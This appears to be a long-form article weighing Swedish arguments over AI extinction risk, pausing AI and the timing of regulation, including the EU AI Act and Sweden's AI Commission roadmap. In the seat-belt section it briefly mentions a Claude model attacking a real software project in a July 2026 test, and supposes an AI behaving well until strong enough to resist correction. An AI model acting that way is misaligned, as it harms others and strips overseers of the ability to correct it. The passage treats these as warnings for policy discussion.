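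A six-month delay in AI would add little to the risk of extinction from natural dangers. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been (1 − 1/10,000)^200,000, or about two in a billion. With an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 14 percent. The true risk is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in 100,000 a year. Even if AI could eliminate that risk, a six-month delay would add only about 1 in 200,000 to the probability of extinction.

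Forecasters cited by Grace and colleagues put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent. Even if the risk is that low, a pause would need to remove only about 1/760 of it to offset the extra exposure to natural dangers.

Deutsch's argument is stronger against a halt lasting centuries, which is closer to what he means when he warns about societies that stop creating knowledge. It is also harder to dismiss for dangers people create, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, because these are probably much more likely than a fatal asteroid. Yet new knowledge can make such dangers worse. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who showed in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could instead design novel biochemical weapons. Whether faster progress makes people safer depends on whether defences improve faster than weapons, and Deutsch's general principle doesn't establish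 whether they will.

### Harm first, law second

In the autumn of 2023 Sundin extended his argument against pausing AI to regulation, writing in an op-ed in the newspaper Expressen that AI needed no regulation "at all right now". He argued that AI had caused few actual harms, that regulation would hold back progress, and that the technology was too new for anyone to know what to regulate. He used seat belts as his model for regulation. People first drove cars, then found out how they got hurt in them, and then passed laws to deal with those injuries.

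Legislators who wait in this way can see which dangers are real and avoid burdening a new industry with rules against imaginary ones. But the wait can be long, even when a good solution exists. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and Sweden did not require people in front seats to wear one until 1975. By then more than a thousand people were dying on Swedish roads every year.

Society could survive that delay because each crash killed only a few people and others could learn from it. A harm that cannot be undone would break this sequence, because nobody would be left to pass the law. Sundin's model could still work if smaller accidents of the same kind came first as warnings and governments acted on them. The Claude model that attacked a real software project in a test in July 2026 may be one such warning. Sundin's model fails if a capable AI behaves well until it is strong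 enough to resist correction, or if nobody survives the first serious accident.

Drug regulation offers a middle course. In the early 1960s the drug thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and several countries then introduced or tightened requirements to test new drugs before sale. Legislators acted after the harm, as Sundin recommends, but they did not wait for each new drug to injure people. Someone who accepts the seat-belt example could apply the same reasoning to AI and require tests of the most powerful models after the first serious incidents.

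The claim that AI had caused few harms was the weakest of the three reasons in Expressen, even at the time. Dutch tax authorities had used a self-learning system to help select childcare benefit claims for checks, and they wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters in a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Sundin could reply that existing law covers much of this, and that officials made the decisions.

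Sundin's claim that nobody knew what to regulate was stronger. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and then had to fit a new kind of product into a draft built around specific uses of AI. David Haber, who advised the EU on the law, wrote in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT almost derailed it. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the draft, later said that "under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created", as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. The law journal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that, for new technology in general, the urge to legislate usually exceeds the justification for it.

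Waiting to regulate also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Sundin describes the first half of this dilemma well. His words "right now" suggest that he would accept rules at some later point, but he needs a way to tell when that point has come and whether it will still be early enough to change the technology.

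### Y2K, Golden Rice and the tech panic

Sundin sees the fear of AI as another tech panic, his term for public fear of a new technology when that fear later proves unfounded. He compares it to the Y2K problem, among other things. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. People feared this would cause power cuts and bank failures, but almost nothing happened.

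The Y2K defect was real, though the fear of it was exaggerated. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing it, and they mostly fixed it in time. Some of the errors they missed did damage. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less than the United States, also had few serious failures. They probably benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere, and some of the American spending was probably unnecessary.

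The Y2K bug was an easier problem than superintelligence, because engineers knew the date and could test a program by setting its clock forward. It is also an awkward example for someone who wants less alarm, since people funded the repairs because they were alarmed. Sundin ran into the same difficulty on Twitter after the Aftonbladet exchange, when he put the risk of AGI destroying humanity at 0 percent because humanity would prevent it. Häggström answered that he hoped for that outcome too, but that people would have to take the risk seriously to bring it about.

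Golden Rice is a stronger example. Scientists announced in 2000 that they had modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Activists destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States found the rice safe to eat in 2017 and 2018. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but a court stopped this in April 2024 after Greenpeace and others brought a case.

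Sundin is right that fear has kept a useful crop from people who needed it, but technical problems also contributed to the two-decade delay. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than local varieties, so breeders had to start again with another version.

A list of unfounded fears also leaves out the fears that came true. In 1925 the makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in the United States after workers died producing the additive. Sales resumed in 1926, after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. That pause ended too soon, because the lead harmed children's brains all over the world. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

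Not every important invention causes a panic. Currier (2026) quotes a New York Times article by Andrew Heisel, who went through more than 40,000 newspaper articles from the telephone's first 30 years and found no evidence of a panic about it. If people do not automatically panic about new technology, the fear of AI may be a response to something about AI. That fear could still be mistaken, but the history of other inventions cannot show that it is.

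### The EU pauses its own rules

Sundin appears to have said very little in public about the EU AI Act. The Expressen op-ed implies that the EU legislated too early, but that doesn't mean he would repeal the Act now that it is law. Other Swedes have been more direct. In June 2025 the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

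The EU has since granted part of that wish. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps select job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this for a broad pause on regulation. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the changes as more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

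The European Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards. The bodies writing them had missed an August 2025 deadline, so companies did not know exactly how to comply and authorities did not know what to check. This fits Sundin's complaint that legislators acted before anyone knew what to regulate, although late standards do not show that the rules themselves are wrong.

The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by whether training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold not far below outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4. Developers may keep training such models, but they must assess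 and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU has thus delayed the rules for recruitment and credit, where mistakes are mostly small enough to correct afterwards and Sundin's seat-belt model works fairly well, while keeping those for the most powerful models, where waiting for the harm is most dangerous.

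## The dispute over doomsday rhetoric and Sundin's part in Swedish AI policy

Sundin also argues that doomsday rhetoric drew attention away from problems AI was already causing, such as fraud. In his account, the pause letter was really meant to put human extinction on the agenda. The media amplified the message, and in September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted it.

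### Whose warning von der Leyen quoted

Sundin is partly right about the letter's aim. Tegmark told the Guardian in September 2023 that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and he considered it a success because alarm about AI had gone from taboo to mainstream. But nobody had hidden this aim. The letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and then asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

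Von der Leyen (2023) quoted a different text in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, crediting "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" with the warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warning comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. The statement did not call for a pause, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

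Sundin could answer that the pause letter made such a statement respectable, and he may be right. Tegmark signed both the letter and the statement. Still, the warning that reached the European Parliament came partly from the people building the technology, which does not fit well with a story about campaigners and the media.

The warning also had little visible effect on what von der Leyen proposed. She urged the Parliament to finish the AI Act, which long predated the warning, and suggested an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. Her new initiative was to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. She also predicted that AI would improve healthcare and raise productivity, and parts of the speech were close to Sundin's own views.

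### How much doom was there in the Swedish debate?

*Setting the AI Agenda*, a study by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), offers a rough test of whether talk of extinction came to dominate the AI debate in Sweden. They found 318 opinion pieces mentioning AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023, but only 74 were really about AI. Three researchers, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these 74 between them and judged whether risk was central to each argument. They classed concrete problems, such as biased facial recognition, as short-term risks, and hypothetical or existential ones as long-term risks.

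| Main concern | Op-eds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | 11 | 15% |
| Short-term risk | 31 | 42% |
| No risk | 32 | 43% |

The number of op-eds rose sharply from January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, with the largest increase in those about short-term risks. At least on opinion pages, the problems Sundin wanted people to discuss got more attention in 2023 than before, and more than extinction did.

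The few warnings about the long term did not come from a broad movement. One mathematician, probably Häggström, wrote four of them. Computer scientists wrote 15 op-eds, but none centred on long-term risk, and no politician or campaigning organisation wrote one that did.

Bruinsma and colleagues left out ordinary news coverage and broadcasting, although a single programme can reach more people than all 11 op-eds. They write in their introduction that much international media attention had turned to long-term risk and extinction after the pause letter, which is close to what Sundin says. One of them, Moa Johansson, had also taken part in the debate, co-writing an op-ed in Göteborgs-Posten in February 2023 under a headline about AI scare stories hiding the real problems. Another researcher classified that op-ed, so her involvement probably did not affect the count.

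The date of Johansson's op-ed fits poorly with Sundin's account. It appeared a month before the pause letter and six days after the same newspaper printed a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Swedes were already arguing about extinction and whether it was a distraction before Tegmark's institute published anything about a pause.

ChatGPT explains much of the attention. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (Fri Tanke, 2023), an afterword to his own book on AI, Häggström describes how headlines turned a subject for experts into one that people discussed in schools and workplaces. He dates the new era to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot. *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate* (Olsson, 2023) reports that the media met the letter with "mostly ridicule" or indifference, though it did bring Tegmark podcast interviews and a talk on national radio.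 Olsson, a columnist who leans towards optimism, thought that Andreessen was winning. This is one man's impression, but it counts against the idea that the press simply passed the warning on.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many people who disagree with Sundin about almost everything else share his complaint. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues answered the pause letter by calling for attention to harms AI was already causing. In Sweden, Wickberg (2023) argued in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. Gebru wants stricter rules for those companies now, whereas Sundin argued in Expressen that AI had caused few actual harms. He can consistently say this and still worry about fraud, which is illegal with or without AI. But if AI is causing few harms, there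 are few for talk of extinction to draw attention away from.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI crowds out concern about its immediate harms. They ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

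AI risk may distract governments from other problems, because ministers' time and research budgets are limited in a way that worry is not. In his Lund lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of fate"), Häggström (2025) called the handling of AI larger and more urgent than other great questions, including climate change. If he is wrong about the risk, a government that followed him would waste effort. That distraction would be a result of his being wrong about extinction, so it cannot also be evidence that he is wrong.

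### "No ifs or buts"

The most bitter quarrel was over an episode of *Sommar* that Tegmark hosted on 1 August 2023. *Sommar* is a popular Swedish radio series in which guests talk about their lives and choose the music. Near the start, Tegmark said that the AI that people are trying to build will "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin quoted the passage in his March 2024 Quillette article and commented that there were "no ifs or buts", only "the promise of certain doom".

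Häggström replied the same month with a list of quotations, giving the time of each so that anyone who knows Swedish can check them:

- **1:37** Tegmark says that AI will "probably" (*antagligen*) wipe out humanity.
- **2:05** He asks what people can do today to change direction.
- **3:48** He compares extinction to a child cycling over a precipice despite repeated warnings. If humanity avoids the precipice, he says, its future can be much better than its past.
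- **54:45** He describes a superintelligence under human control, which would cure diseases, lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate.
- **56:10** He says that his activism is also meant to preserve these possibilities.
- **1:04:00** He says that people are the ones building AI and will call the shots if they make sure to keep control.

Häggström is right that Tegmark was not predicting "certain doom". Throughout the talk, Tegmark described what would happen if the present course continued, and he asked his listeners to leave it. That request would make no sense if he thought they were doomed whatever they did.

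Sundin could have made a better criticism by objecting to the word "probably" itself. It means more likely than not, which is far above the median answers in the surveys of AI researchers. Tegmark told a national audience that their deaths were likely and near, and the detailed account of a good future came almost an hour later. Someone who thinks all such numbers are guesses has good reason to object to a guess that high. By turning "probably" into "certain", Sundin gave Häggström an easy rebuttal and lost the chance to ask where Tegmark's confidence came from.

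Häggström also accused Sundin of lying and counting on Quillette's readers not to know Swedish. The quotations do not prove that. Sundin himself included the word "probably" just above the sentence that ignored it, which would be an odd thing to do if he meant to deceive readers. Whatever his motive, he was unfair to Tegmark, because he left out everything hopeful in the talk and most of his readers had no way of finding out.

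Häggström exaggerates too. In a comment under his post, he places Sundin among accelerationists who want to speed up AI whatever the consequences and with no thought for safety. But even in his parody of the pause letter, Sundin had kept the demand for shared safety protocols.

The two men had already fallen out over Häggström's thought experiment about Lex Luthor, the villain in the Superman stories. Häggström complains that Sundin "grossly" misrepresented its point in Quillette, even after the two had discussed it in a long email exchange in December 2023. He gives evidence for his complaint about the radio talk but not for this one. He says he is too tired of the argument to go into it again, and his post neither describes the thought experiment nor explains what Sundin got wrong.

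### The commission and the "very low probability"

Häggström ended his post by worrying that Sundin's new job was "a small sign of governmental dysfunction". On 7 December 2023 the Swedish government had appointed an AI Commission to propose how the country could develop and use AI sustainably and safely. Carl-Henric Svanberg, then chairman of Volvo, led it, and Sundin was one of ten other members. Most of the rest came from universities, business, trade unions and the public sector.

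The AI Commission (2024) delivered its *Roadmap for Sweden* in November 2024, more than seven months early, because it thought the decisions were urgent. The roadmap gives existential risk less than a page. The members write that concerns about it "need to be taken into account", but regret that parts of the public discussion have focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". Sundin counts the chapter on risk as a personal success.

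The sentence does not name the risks, but it comes under the heading "AI - an existential risk?", just after a paragraph about the pause letter, so almost all readers will take it to mean existential risk. The commission gives no figure or source for the low probability.

This is hard to reconcile with what Sundin had said the year before. If all estimates of the danger are guesses, "very low" is a guess too. To give readers something to examine, Sundin could have argued instead that extraordinary claims deserve a low probability until somebody produces evidence, or the commission could have cited the skilled forecasters whose estimate was far below that of the AI experts.

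The commission also describes the danger in a form that is easy to dismiss, as a worry that AI systems will develop "a will of their own" and come to see people as a threat. Russell's argument about badly specified goals does not depend on either assumption.

But the members also proposed a Swedish institute for AI security, with SEK 30 million a year and a research fund of SEK 50 million. It would study the risks of AI, test AI systems in its own laboratory and work with similar bodies in countries such as Britain and Japan. If it found a risk to be "imaginary or exaggerated", it would have a clear duty to say so.

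That duty sounds like something Sundin would propose, and it is reasonable as long as the institute is just as free to report that a risk is worse than people think. The AI Commission does want it to highlight real dangers. The demand that all work on risk rest on evidence is a problem, because the best evidence about superintelligence would arrive too late to be useful. An institute could address this by looking for early signs, as its British counterpart did when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Such tests provide the data Sundin asks for, perhaps early enough to meet Häggström's concern about timing.

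### Free AI tools for every Swede

The roadmap is mostly about using AI more. The official version contains 75 proposals (AI-kommissionen, 2025). One of the boldest is "AI for all", under which the government would give every citizen free access to a selection of AI services it had checked for quality. People would find them on a website called the AI hub, along with courses and forecasts of the skills employers will need.

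The proposal is modelled on the home PC reform of the 1990s. From 1998, Swedish employees could rent a computer through their employer and pay for it from their pre-tax salary, which put computers in a great many homes. The proposal is consistent with Sundin's explanation of Spotify's success.

A family could use a subsidised computer for years, but an AI subscription has to be paid every month, usually to an American company. At a typical price of about SEK 200 a month, subscriptions for eight million adults would cost roughly SEK 19 billion a year. In AI-kommissionen's presentation slides, the total for all the proposals it had priced is about SEK 12 billion over five years. The state would therefore need a very large discount or a much more limited offer. The commission seems to have recognised this, since it wanted a task force to negotiate with suppliers and cap both the cost and the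 duration.

Price may not be the main obstacle either. The AI Commission cites a survey in which 30 percent of the population had used an AI tool in 2023, including 60 percent of people aged 18 to 34 and 5 percent of those aged 65 to 84. ChatGPT had a free version throughout that year, so most of the older people who didn't use AI tools must have had some other reason. Two less eye-catching proposals deal with this more directly. The commission wanted to give SEK 100 million a year to adult education and the same amount to public libraries, where people could try the tools with help.

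### EU rules and the danger of delay

The commission was milder on regulation than Sundin had been in Expressen. It accepted that rules can build trust, and it welcomed the AI Act's ban on the most dangerous uses. But it complained that strict or unclear rules keep new tools out of Europe. Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023 everywhere except the EU, and Meta held back a model in July 2024. The commission warned that a delay of even six months can badly hurt companies that compete globally. It wanted Swedish officials to influence EU proposals earlier, and its slides sum up the message as "Inte reglera för tidigt" ("Don't regulate too early").

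The commission had asked for a national AI strategy in 2025, money in that year's spring budget and a task force in the prime minister's office. The government sent the roadmap out for comment, and the finance ministry was still receiving replies in June, after the spring budget. The government went further than the commission had asked on EU rules when Kristersson called for a pause that same month.

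In one of the replies, *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), Lund University supported a national strategy and more money for research and teaching, but found the roadmap's attitude to EU rules rather defensive. It argued that the question is how to regulate AI, not whether to. It also said the roadmap lacked long-term scenarios, such as what happens when professionals lose skills they have handed over to machines. Since the commission never clearly defined AI, the university asked what "AI for all" was supposed to teach.

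Lund University's most damaging criticism was that the commission offered little detailed evidence for the benefits of using AI so widely or for the dangers of not doing so. AI-kommissionen cites a forecast that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's yearly output by about 9 percent within ten years, against 2 percent if the country is slow. Consultants produced that forecast for Google, which sells AI. Another estimate, that AI could save the public sector SEK 140 billion a year, is a rough 2020 calculation by a government agency and the consultancy McKinsey. The university noted that both estimates are disputed and suggested studying the AI systems that public authorities have already used for years.

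The commission thus asked for evidence before it would take the worst risks seriously, but accepted thin evidence for the gains. A wrong growth forecast wastes some money and the next government can correct it, but no one could correct a mistake about extinction. That is a reason to be more careful about extinction than about growth, and the commission did the opposite.

AI-kommissionen warned twice in its slides of "fara vid dröjsmål" ("danger in delay"), and its main evidence was Sweden's fall from 17th to 25th place in an international AI ranking in a single year. Sundin and his colleagues wanted to frighten politicians into acting before the damage was visible, as Tegmark was trying to do on the radio.
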